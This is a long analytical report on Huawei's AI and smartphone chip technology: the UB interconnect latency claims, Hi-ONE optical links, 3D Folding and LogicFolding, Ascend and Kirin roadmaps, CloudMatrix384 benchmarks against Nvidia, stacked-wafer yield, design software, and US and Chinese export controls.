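The deployed system is only partly unified. Huawei's own description, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), lists three separate networks. UB links the chips inside the SuperPoD, RDMA links one SuperPoD to another, and an Ethernet network handles management and storage. Huawei kept the RDMA and Ethernet networks for compatibility with existing data centres, according to the paper.

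### Five hundred times faster than what?

The factor of about 500 given by He compares UB's 100 nanoseconds with the tens of microseconds typical of "TCP/IP-class stacks", which implies a starting point of about 50 microseconds. The end of the same paper gives a different range, from hundreds of microseconds to hundreds of nanoseconds.

TCP/IP, the internet's general-purpose software, is the wrong baseline for an AI cluster. Liu and colleagues say traditional AI clusters use InfiniBand or RDMA over Ethernet between machines. Li's figure for RDMA is 2 microseconds, so a fall to 100 nanoseconds would be a 20-fold improvement.

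The figure of 100 nanoseconds is doubtful too. Liu and colleagues report that on CloudMatrix384, one half of a two-part chip takes 218 nanoseconds to reach memory on the other half. Reaching another chip takes 929 nanoseconds through one layer of switches and 2,500 through two. CloudMatrix384 uses an earlier version of UB, but Xu gave a figure of 2.1 microseconds for the next version eight months before He's paper. Xu said the best existing technology took about 3 microseconds between cabinets and that cutting even 0.1 microseconds was difficult.

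| Comparison | Without UB | With UB | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| He, against TCP/IP | tens of microseconds | about 0.1 µs | about 500 times |
| Li, simulated 64-byte read against RDMA | 2.19 µs | about 0.5 µs | 4.4 times |
| Xu, between cabinets, against the best existing technology | about 3 µs | 2.1 µs | 1.4 times |

The size of the machine also limits how fast its parts can exchange data. Huawei's next SuperPoD, the Atlas 950, takes up 1,000 square metres. If that area is square, each side is about 32 metres long, and light in a glass fibre takes about 320 nanoseconds to travel that far and back. Switches and memory add further delay. A read in 100 nanoseconds is therefore possible only between parts that are close together, and He does not specify the distance.

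NVLink is harder for UB to beat than RDMA is. Nvidia's NVL72 system connects 72 of its AI chips (GPUs) in one rack, and as Liu and colleagues note, these GPUs can already read and write one another's memory directly. UB therefore can't gain much over NVLink by removing network software. Neither He nor Xu gives a latency for NVLink. The UB figure to compare with it would be the 929 nanoseconds, since the NVL72 also has a single layer of switches.

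Huawei's CloudMatrix384 paper raises a more basic doubt about the emphasis on latency. It says that moving data from one node (a group of eight AI chips) to another adds less than a microsecond, and that this hardly matters because modern AI work depends mostly on bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second. Liu and colleagues, whose figures imply that the move adds about 1.6 microseconds, argue that such delays do slow the exchange between experts. Latency affects experts more than it affects a program that moves large blocks of data, because experts exchange many small messages and then wait for the last to arrive.

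### Hi-ONE: light beside the chip

Faster communication requires higher-bandwidth links as well as simpler protocols. He writes that copper cables work well at 400 gigabits per second per AI chip but become impractical at several terabits per second. At those speeds, electrical signals fade over shorter distances, and the cables become too bulky to install.

Huawei's High-density Optical-interconnect-Node Engine (Hi-ONE) is a module that converts electrical signals to light close to the chip's package. It carries 8 terabits (one terabyte) per second, which matches Epoch AI's figure for how much an Ascend 950 can send. The module shortens the electrical part of the route from about 100 centimetres to 5, and the full link can reach 100 metres, compared with less than one metre for copper.

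Sending a gigabyte takes 20 milliseconds at 400 gigabits per second and one millisecond at 8 terabits per second. For large transfers, this saves more time than UB can by removing a few microseconds. But light in fibre travels no faster than a signal in a good copper cable, so Hi-ONE barely changes the delay of a short message. It can even lengthen that delay, because it allows machines to be placed farther apart.

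To save power, Hi-ONE's designers replaced the usual signal processor with simpler analog circuits and relied on UB to handle the extra errors. At 8 terabits per second, saving one picojoule per bit reduces power use by 8 watts per module, or about 65 kilowatts over 8,192 chips. He does not publish the energy per bit or the error rate.

The error rate matters because many chips wait for one another. If one bit in 100 million arrives wrong and the system resends every damaged 512-byte packet, only about one packet in 24,000 needs resending, so the average delay hardly changes. But if 8,192 chips each send one packet and all wait for the last to arrive, more than a quarter of these exchanges will include at least one resend. The design works well only if resending is quick or errors are much rarer than this.

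### 3D Folding: area against edge

He's argument about the chip itself is geometric. In a typical AI chip, the logic sits in the middle of the package, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and communication circuits along its edges and voltage regulators around the package. All data and current enter through the edges. For a square die with sides of length N,

computing capacity ∝ N²

memory bandwidth, links and power ∝ N

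Doubling the side gives four times as much computing but only twice as much edge, so each computing circuit gets half as much data and current. He concludes that better transistors cannot solve the problem. They may worsen it, since denser logic needs more data through the same edge.

3D Folding moves these supplies to the faces of the die. Power comes in through the back, and optical modules carry the external links. Memory sits directly on the logic, joined by the copper-to-copper bonding that the Kirin uses. Anything spread over a face grows with N², as computing does. He sees this as reversing the separation of processor and memory that began in the era of Intel's 8086, when standard connections let the makers of each develop their products independently.

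The formula is correct as long as each millimetre of edge carries a fixed amount of data, but engineers keep raising that amount. Epoch AI lists a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 22 for their successor, Rubin, and both place the memory beside the logic. Manufacturing equipment also limits dies to about 850 square millimetres, so they cannot keep growing. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI attributes the reduction to the difficulty of making large dies without defects. If the dies are square, the smaller ones have 29% more edge per square millimetre.

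LogicFolding makes the shortage worse, as Epoch AI points out, because a second layer of logic adds computing without adding any edge. Moving memory to the face helps, but a die has only two faces however many layers of logic it has, and memory, power and cooling must share them. With k layers, computing grows as k · N² while the area of the faces still grows as N². He Tingbo also does not explain how an optical module a few centimetres from the chip becomes a resource on its surface. The case for putting memory on logic is strong, but the geometry does not show that 3D Folding is inevitable, as she claims.

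### The Ascend roadmap

Huawei plans to use conventional packaging in its AI chips until about 2030. According to He, these chips will combine several dies side by side with some coarser forms of stacking, and the Ascend 990 will be the first AI chip to use LogicFolding. The July version of her paper keeps the 2030 date, TrendForce reports. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship stacked logic in its Feynman chips in 2028.

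| Year | Chip | 8-bit computing power (PFLOPS) | Largest planned SuperPoD | LogicFolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Ascend 910C | – | 384 chips | No |
| 2026 | Ascend 950 | 1 | 8,192 chips | No |
| 2027 | Ascend 960 | 2 | 15,488 chips | No |
| 2028 | Ascend 970 | 4 | – | No |
| 2029 | Ascend 980 | – | – | No |
| 2030 | Ascend 990 | – | – | Yes |

One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations per second. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions. The 950PR, planned for early 2026, has cheaper, slower memory and is meant for reading prompts. The 950DT, due in the fourth quarter, has faster memory for training and for generating text.

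Xu's forecasts for whole systems show where Huawei expects the speed to come from.

| Step | Number of chips | Training speed | Training speed per chip | Inference speed | Inference speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 A3 to Atlas 950 | 21 times | 17 times | 0.8 times | 26.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Atlas 950 to Atlas 960 | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 1.7 times | 4.1 times | 2.2 times |

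The Atlas 900 A3 came out in March 2025, and Huawei scheduled the Atlas 950 for the end of 2026. The forecasts imply that throughput grows five- to sevenfold per year over that period, which is within He's range for AI of "up to 10". But nearly all of the growth comes from adding chips, and training throughput per chip falls. The planned step to the Atlas 960 is smaller and relies much more on better chips.

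He Tingbo expects 3D Folding to contribute most of the projected hundredfold growth in hardware integration after 2030, but she doesn't define integration, so the projection can't yet be tested. If she means the number of transistors in one package, raising density from 155 to 400 million per square millimetre would contribute a factor of 2.6, and larger packages and additional layers would have to contribute the remaining factor of 39. If she means the number of chips in one system, the Atlas 950 alone would bring a 21-fold increase.

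### What CloudMatrix384 achieved

The best evidence comes from the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which is already in use. Xu said in September 2025 that Huawei had deployed more than 300 of them for over 20 customers. For the CloudMatrix384 paper, Huawei's engineers ran DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and compared the results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 and the H800, a version of the H100 made for China.

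Running a model has two phases. In prefill, the system processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of computing. In decode, it produces the answer token by token and must repeatedly read the model from memory. The last two columns show each speed divided by the chip's theoretical computing power in TFLOPS, or trillions of calculations per second.

| System | Prefill, tokens per second per chip | Decode, tokens per second per chip | Prefill per TFLOPS | Decode per TFLOPS |
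|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix384 | 5,655 | 1,943 | 3.76 | 1.29 |
| H100 with SGLang software | 6,288 | 2,172 | 3.18 | 1.10 |
| H800, DeepSeek's public service | 4,026 | 1,850 | 2.03 | 0.93 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 2,325 | 3.96 | 1.17 |

Per chip, the Ascend was about 10% slower than the H100 in both phases, a good result given that it has about three quarters of the H100's theoretical computing power. Huawei emphasizes the last two columns, where its system usually leads. That measure favours Huawei in decode, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so a chip with less computing power can look more efficient without having a better network. The tests also used different batch sizes, and the decode figures for both CloudMatrix384 and the H100 assume that the system correctly predicts an extra token 70% of the time.

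One experiment better isolates the network's effect. When prompts repeat earlier text, the system can fetch stored results instead of recomputing them. The engineers compared fetching them through UB and through the ordinary data-centre network, on otherwise identical equipment. UB raised prefill throughput by up to 1.52 times, which is a more realistic guide to the benefit for users than the factor of 500 for a single memory access.

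Exchanging data with the experts was also faster. With 256 processor dies, sending tokens to the experts took 152 microseconds on CloudMatrix384 and 194 on H800s connected by RDMA. Collecting the results took 149 microseconds on CloudMatrix384 and 360 on the H800s. But the sending step on CloudMatrix384 used only 54 of the roughly 196 gigabytes per second available to each die.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to Huawei's software, which made all the processor's cores wait for one another between steps. Those pauses had hardly mattered on a slow network, but on UB a single synchronisation operation could account for about 15% of execution time. Their new software lets each piece of work start as soon as its data arrives, attaches the "ready" signal to the data, and takes account of how far each message has to go. On up to 256 dies of a production system, it cut the time for the exchange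 by up to 52.4%, but the time per output token by at most 11.1%. If both figures came from the same run, the exchange had taken up about a fifth of the time per token. He is right that delays at different layers are connected, since the software's delays mattered more once the network was faster.

CloudMatrix384 also shows that in AI, τ can fall by one measure while rising by another. Each chip produced 1,943 tokens per second with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, but only 538 with a limit of 15 milliseconds, because it could serve just 8 requests at a time instead of 96. Under the tighter limit, each user's answer arrived more than three times as fast, but the average chip time per token more than tripled, so an operator has to choose which of the two times to reduce.

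### Beside Nvidia's newer systems

Nvidia has released newer chips since the H100, which dates from 2022. Xu compared the Atlas 950 with a Rubin system that Nvidia then called NVL144. He said Huawei's system would have 56.8 times as many processors and 6.7 times as much computing power, though it would fill 160 cabinets and Nvidia's only one rack. Each Nvidia processor would therefore be about 8.5 times as powerful as each Huawei processor. Nvidia was then counting each die as a processor, with two dies to a package, so the ratio per package is about 17, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 17.5 for 2027.

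The networks also differ in how much bandwidth they guarantee between chips. In Nvidia's Blackwell rack, each of the 72 GPUs can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others while all of them are sending. CloudMatrix384 provides about 400 gigabytes per second per chip under the same conditions, but for 384 chips. The Atlas 950 has no such guarantee. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole machine, and traffic between distant chips has to share links. Each chip can put a terabyte per second into the network, but may not be able to send that much to a distant chip. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the bandwidth between two halves of the machine, which would show how severe the sharing is.

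Power consumption is Huawei's weakest point. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CloudMatrix384 draws about four times as much power as the Blackwell NVL72 and provides about 1.7 times its computing power. By that estimate, it needs well over twice as much power for the same amount of computing. A large SuperPoD can finish a job sooner, but it uses more electricity to do so.

Software adds to the disadvantage. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend systems, found that the Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, supports only some of the Nvidia version's features, and that the supported features vary from release to release. Training has been harder still. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a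 run and went back to Nvidia.

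## Can Huawei keep to its roadmap without EUV lithography?

Huawei plans to raise the clock speed of its top phone processor every year until 2029, using the kind of lithography its suppliers already have. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads its consumer business, acknowledged that China still depends on DUV while its researchers try to build EUV machines, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026). Yu also called EUV essential for advanced chips, but in May He Tingbo had told reporters that Huawei could advance significantly without it, according to Fortune. Both can be right, since a stacked chip can keep improving for years and still trail one made with EUV.

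### Four gigahertz by 2029

In May, He published a clock speed for each year's performance core. The status column combines her table with later reports.

| Chip | Top clock speed (GHz) | Increase over the previous chip | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro (2025) | 2.75 | 4% | On sale |
| Kirin 2026 | 3.1 | 13% | On sale since September |
| Kirin 2027 | 3.39 | 9% | Chips in testing |
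| Kirin 2028 | 3.71 | 9% | In design |
| Kirin 2029 | 4 | 8% | In design |

Huawei has kept to the plan so far. The first folded chip shipped at the promised 3.1 GHz. In October, Huawei's Xu Songyu said that the company already had its successor, the Kirin 2027, and that every test result had met expectations, 雷峰网 reports. The later chips are less certain. TechSoda writes that both the 2028 and 2029 designs had reached final verification by July, which would be very early for a chip due in 2029. He's own table lists them only as "pre-silicon", and Ahmad and Wagner treat their speeds as targets.

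Ahmad and Wagner also show the roadmap continuing to roughly 5 GHz by 2031. In September, He gave the same figure without a firm date, and said that most of the work on the CPU would take place over the next three to five years.

Shorter wires alone are unlikely to get Huawei that far. At 2.75 GHz a signal has 364 picoseconds to travel from one row of flip-flops to the next, and at 4 GHz it has 250. Suppose again that wires cause half of a critical path's delay. Huawei would then have to cut wire delay by 63% to reach 4 GHz through wires alone, and by 90% to reach 5 GHz. Folding has shortened some critical paths by up to 70%, but 20% is typical, and a single slow path is enough to limit the clock. The designers will probably also have to put fewer gates between flip-flops, which tends to reduce the work done per cycle, or raise the voltage, which increases power consumption.

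A phone may also be unable to sustain its chip's top speed, because folding does not remove limits in heat, power or stability. Ahmad and Wagner note that the middle and small cores of the flat Kirin 9030 Pro failed to hold their rated maximum frequencies, a sign of such limits.

### Ten per cent a year and the law's 1.3

From 2025 to 2029, the planned clock speed rises by a factor of 1.45, or 9.8% a year. Over the same four years, He's α of 1.3 for phones would shorten τ by a factor of 2.86. Other improvements would therefore have to contribute a factor of almost 2, or about 18% a year. In tasks that run on one core, most of that would have to come from doing more work per clock cycle. Geekerwan's single-core scores imply that work per cycle rose by only about 1% in the first folded generation.

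However, clock speed is not enough to determine α, because it can understate or overstate progress. The folded AI unit, for example, matched its predecessor's output at a much slower clock because it had more parallel circuits. Clock speed overstates progress when a program spends much of its time waiting for memory. If memory takes up 40% of the running time and doesn't get faster, a 10% faster clock makes the program only 6% faster.

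Huawei could therefore meet its target for α with a clock speed that rises by 10% a year, or even falls, provided that τ means the time a phone takes to finish a task. The published roadmap has no yearly targets for task time.

### Finer bonds and more tiers

The plan for the vertical links is more ambitious than the one for the clock. He Tingbo reports that the Kirin 2027 already has a bonding pitch of 1 micrometre. She expects to match the 720-nanometre pitch of the top metal wires within three years and later to reach 480 nanometres, which would let the pads connect to lower metal layers. The fourth column shows how many pads would fit on a chip the size of the current Kirin.

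| Stage | Bonding pitch | Gear ratio | Pads that fit on 121 mm² | Huawei's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 2026 | 1.5 µm | 2.1 | 54 million | 50 million |
| Kirin 2027 | 1 µm | 1.4 | 121 million | over 100 million |
| Within three years | 0.72 µm | 1 | 233 million | over 200 million |
| Later | 0.48 µm | 0.67 | 524 million | – |

Huawei's counts are consistent with a chip that stays about the same size. The difficulty is aligning the wafers. Today's alignment limit of 0.5 micrometres is a third of the pitch. At a pitch of 480 nanometres, the same proportion would allow only 0.16 micrometres. A temperature difference of 0.4 °C between two 300-millimetre wafers would cause that much misalignment at the edge, even without bowing or machine error. Such a fine pitch is not out of reach, though. *CU-3D* (2026), a paper on software for laying out stacked chips, cites research on wafer bonding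 at a pitch of 400 nanometres, but this laboratory work is still a long way from production of millions of phone processors.

He also expects chips with three, four and more tiers over the next decade, and TrendForce reports that the July version of the paper keeps this plan. The plan depends on bonding at lower temperatures, because adding each wafer heats the finished tiers again. Huawei also wants to end the through-silicon vias at the sixth metal layer (M6) instead of near the top of the wiring. He estimates that this would free more than 30% of the routing space in the upper layers.

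Finer pads alone cannot connect a third tier as densely as the first two. The first two wafers lie face to face, so the pads connect their wiring directly. A third wafer has to attach to the back of one of them, so its signals have to pass through vias in the silicon. Huawei's vias are up to 6 micrometres apart, and at that spacing only a sixteenth as many fit in a given area as pads at 1.5 micrometres. Unless the vias shrink too, designers could fold logic finely between the first two tiers but would have to use the third for blocks that need fewer connections, such as memory.

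The alternative to a third tier is a denser process. Ahmad and Wagner sketch two that SMIC could develop without EUV. The first, which they call N+4, would have gates 54 nm apart and cells 198 nm high, but one more wiring layer would need the process that turns one printed line into four. The second, N+5, would move power wiring to the back of the wafer and reduce cell height to 170 nm. By Huawei's formula, two full tiers of N+4 would fall just short of the 2031 density target, and two of N+5 would exceed it. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible on its own, but expect the combination to take longer, cost more and leave less margin for error than SMIC's previous step.

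### The yield of two wafers

Because Huawei bonds whole wafers, it cannot discard bad dies before stacking them. If 80% of the dies on each wafer work and the faults are random, 64% of the stacks (0.8 × 0.8) have two good dies. Adding a third wafer would reduce the share of stacks with only good dies to 51%.

Out of 100 stacks, 36 fail, wasting the 32 good dies in them. If the manufacturer tested the dies before bonding and placed the good ones individually, the same silicon would yield 80 good stacks, before any losses in bonding.

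He's figure of about 100% yield is consistent with this arithmetic because it almost certainly covers only the vertical connections. She lists it among the bonding specifications. Spare links can replace broken ones, but they can't repair a faulty transistor in a processor core.

Her other remarks support this reading. According to Caixin, she said that the Kirin 2026's yield was already slightly better than its predecessor's, which would be an odd way to describe a near-perfect yield. In October, Xu Songyu said Huawei would work with its partners to raise yield, and recalled that the team had at first been unsure whether it could mass-produce folded chips at a high yield.

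Doing slightly better than the flat chip would be an achievement. In the standard simple model, yield falls exponentially with area. If each of the new 121 mm² dies has an 80% yield, the flat 140 mm² chip would yield 77% at the same defect density, well above the stack's 64%. Huawei could close most of the gap by repairing the lower die, which is mostly cache, because spare rows of memory cells can easily replace faulty ones. Raising that die's yield to 95% would bring the stack to 76%. He's claim is therefore believable for the present layout, but the result would be harder to repeat with busy logic on both tiers.

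### More wafers for every phone

A folded chip needs more silicon than a flat one, even at the same yield. Ignoring losses at the edge, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 505 of the old flat chips or 586 of the new dies. At the yields above, one wafer gives 390 good flat chips, while a pair of wafers gives 375 good stacks, or about 188 per wafer. Each good folded chip therefore takes 2.1 times as much wafer processing as a good flat chip. If the stack's yield matched the flat chip's, it would take 1.7 times as much.

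The extra silicon also matters to Huawei because the same Chinese production lines may have to supply its AI processors. Each folded Kirin uses an additional 101 mm² of silicon, or about a billion square millimetres for ten million phones. That is about as much as in 1.25 million Ascend 950s, each with two 400 mm² dies, not counting faulty dies.

The strain depends on which process makes the extra die. If Geekerwan is right that the lower die uses the older N+2 process, a folded chip needs 14% less N+3 silicon than its flat predecessor, and the additional load falls on N+2. Both processes still need DUV machines. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, at the government's direction. That could add capacity, but Hua Hong would need time to learn these difficult processes.

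Huawei says the roadmap is economically viable but has not published the cost per chip or the number of wafers it can obtain. Only the most expensive Mate 90 models have folded chips, which may mean the chips are scarce or expensive, although companies often introduce new chips in their top models anyway. A folded chip in a mid-priced phone would be better evidence that the costs are manageable.

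### Wafers that do not match

Wafers from different batches also differ in their transistors' threshold voltages, and these differences matter more because Huawei saves power by lowering the supply voltage. By the approximation for gate delay used earlier, if the threshold should be 0.3 volts, a tier where it is 30 millivolts too high has gates about 5% slower at 1.1 volts and 18% slower at the AI unit's 0.55 volts. The same manufacturing error slows the gates more at a lower voltage because the margin above the threshold is smaller, so the designers have to give up some of the time that folding saved.

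To address the mismatch, He proposes spare circuits, compensation that adapts to each chip, and timing checks designed for stacked wafers. Huawei already adjusts the clock on finished chips, which can correct part of it. A factory could also measure its wafers and bond the fast ones to each other. If the tiers come from two different processes, designers can plan for the average difference between them, but not for random variation around it.

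The number of cases to check also grows quickly with each added tier. Designers test a flat circuit with slow, typical and fast transistors, which makes three cases. Two tiers whose transistor speeds vary independently make nine cases, and three tiers make 27, not counting different temperatures and voltages.

### Software for a folded chip

In May, Huawei had only preliminary electronic design automation (EDA) software for folded chips. Chinese suppliers have started to fill the gaps. Cao (2026), in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*, reports that Empyrean Technology, a major Chinese EDA company, has released Argus, a platform for the physical verification of stacked chips. Physical verification comes near the end of the design process and checks whether a layout obeys the factory's rules, but does not decide where the gates should go. The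 day after Huawei's keynote, researchers at Peking University showed a prototype that they say works with LogicFolding and treats the design as truly three-dimensional.

The American companies Synopsys and Cadence sell tools for the whole process, from circuit description to final check. Huawei can't buy these tools because it is on a US trade blacklist. Washington restricted EDA tools for advanced chips in 2022. It extended the restrictions to most of China in 2025, then lifted the extension within two months as part of a deal over rare earths. Ahmad and Wagner see the Peking prototype as a sign of where Chinese EDA is heading, not a replacement for the American products. Analysts cited by Cao also expect that Chinese firms will find it hard to end the Americans' dominance of the market.

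Academic research gives Huawei limited help. *CU-3D*, which has funding from Hong Kong's Research Grants Council, describes a complete flow from circuit description to stacked layout, but one of the earlier methods it cites builds stacked designs with commercial tools for flat chips. Huawei can read such papers freely but may have to rebuild the underlying software before it can use the methods.

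Still, Huawei designed several generations of flat Kirin chips without Western tools, then shipped a folded one. Its design software is evidently good enough to separate a core's computing circuits from its cache. After 2027, the roadmap depends increasingly on splitting the logic itself, which the software handles least well.

### Who supplies the bonding machines?

Huawei has not said whose machines bond its wafers. The candidates are the Austrian company EV Group and Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and Piotech. B.W. Yang, the professor whom TechSoda cites, says money from a Chinese state investment fund has enabled Naura and Piotech to supply tools that can bond wafers at Huawei's 1.5-micrometre pitch.

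AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), which draws on the Korean newspaper ETNews, is more cautious. It describes much of the new Chinese packaging equipment as in early validation, and suggests watching whether customers approve Naura's bonding tools over the following six to twelve months. If that is right, foreign machines probably did at least part of the work for the first folded Kirin. Chinese firms have relevant experience, because they already supply equipment for etching, deposition and polishing in ordinary chip production, and bonding relies on the same processes. Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, reports that China's largest equipment makers are also buying into the field.

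A ban on EV Group's machines would therefore hurt Huawei more now than in a few years, and do the most damage to its plans for finer pitches. In *Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law reframes packaging-led scaling as China’s post-sanctions roadmap*, the consultancy Sinolytics identifies stacking equipment and advanced EDA as likely targets for further controls if Huawei shows that the approach works.

### What follows for export controls

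Ahmad and Wagner conclude that the controls changed the problem China has to solve without ending its progress. SMIC achieves its density with more processing steps and at higher cost, and China is not closing the gap with the leading foundries, so Huawei's progress does not show that the controls have failed. Ahmad and Wagner also warn that sanctions on SMIC alone become less effective as its knowledge spreads to other factories.

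Supporters of tighter controls want to restrict China's access to DUV machines. Folding strengthens their case because each folded chip requires more wafers processed on those machines. In April 2026, members of both US parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to China and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, according to Tom's Hardware. The findings in the *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) name Huawei, SMIC and Hua Hong, as well as Naura, one of the possible sources of Chinese bonding tools.

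The bill would also stop foreign engineers from servicing machines already in China. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that this could make Huawei's existing equipment obsolete within a few years. The timing would depend on whether Chinese technicians can maintain the machines and find parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that the United States could prolong its lead if its allies adopted and enforced the same controls. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon and Canon as the main targets, which means allied firms would bear much of the cost.

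Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Research describes a different risk in The Next Web's *Huawei’s ‘chip queen’ returns from seven years in the shadows*. She says Huawei is offering foreign governments and companies a choice between cooperating and facing a rival Chinese ecosystem that could make them lose business in China and perhaps elsewhere. That threat is more credible if Huawei can keep to its schedule. This is one reason to treat the announcement of a roadmap to 2031 as partly a message to governments.

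The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). On 22 July, TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) described the bill as still before the legislature.

The US government tightened other controls on 19 November. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers Chinese companies' use of AI chips in foreign data centres and exports of such chips to five more countries, but does not mention bonding machines or LogicFolding. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also makes it harder for foundries and packaging firms to show that an advanced chip falls outside the strictest controls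 when its designer lacks US approval. This limits access to foreign factories but does not stop Huawei from stacking chips made in China.

China has also proposed restricting exports of design technology for stacked AI chips. Its commerce and science ministries published the proposal on 16 October in a draft list of controlled technologies, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The commerce ministry said the revision was routine and targeted no country. The draft exempts anything already public, so it would not cover what He Tingbo has published. It may not cover the Kirin's design either, because the Kirin is a phone processor, but it would probably cover the design of folded Ascend chips. He Tingbo has called for an open set of design tools that companies beyond Huawei would help to build. Under the draft, sharing unpublished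 methods for AI chips with foreign partners could require permission from Beijing as well as Washington.
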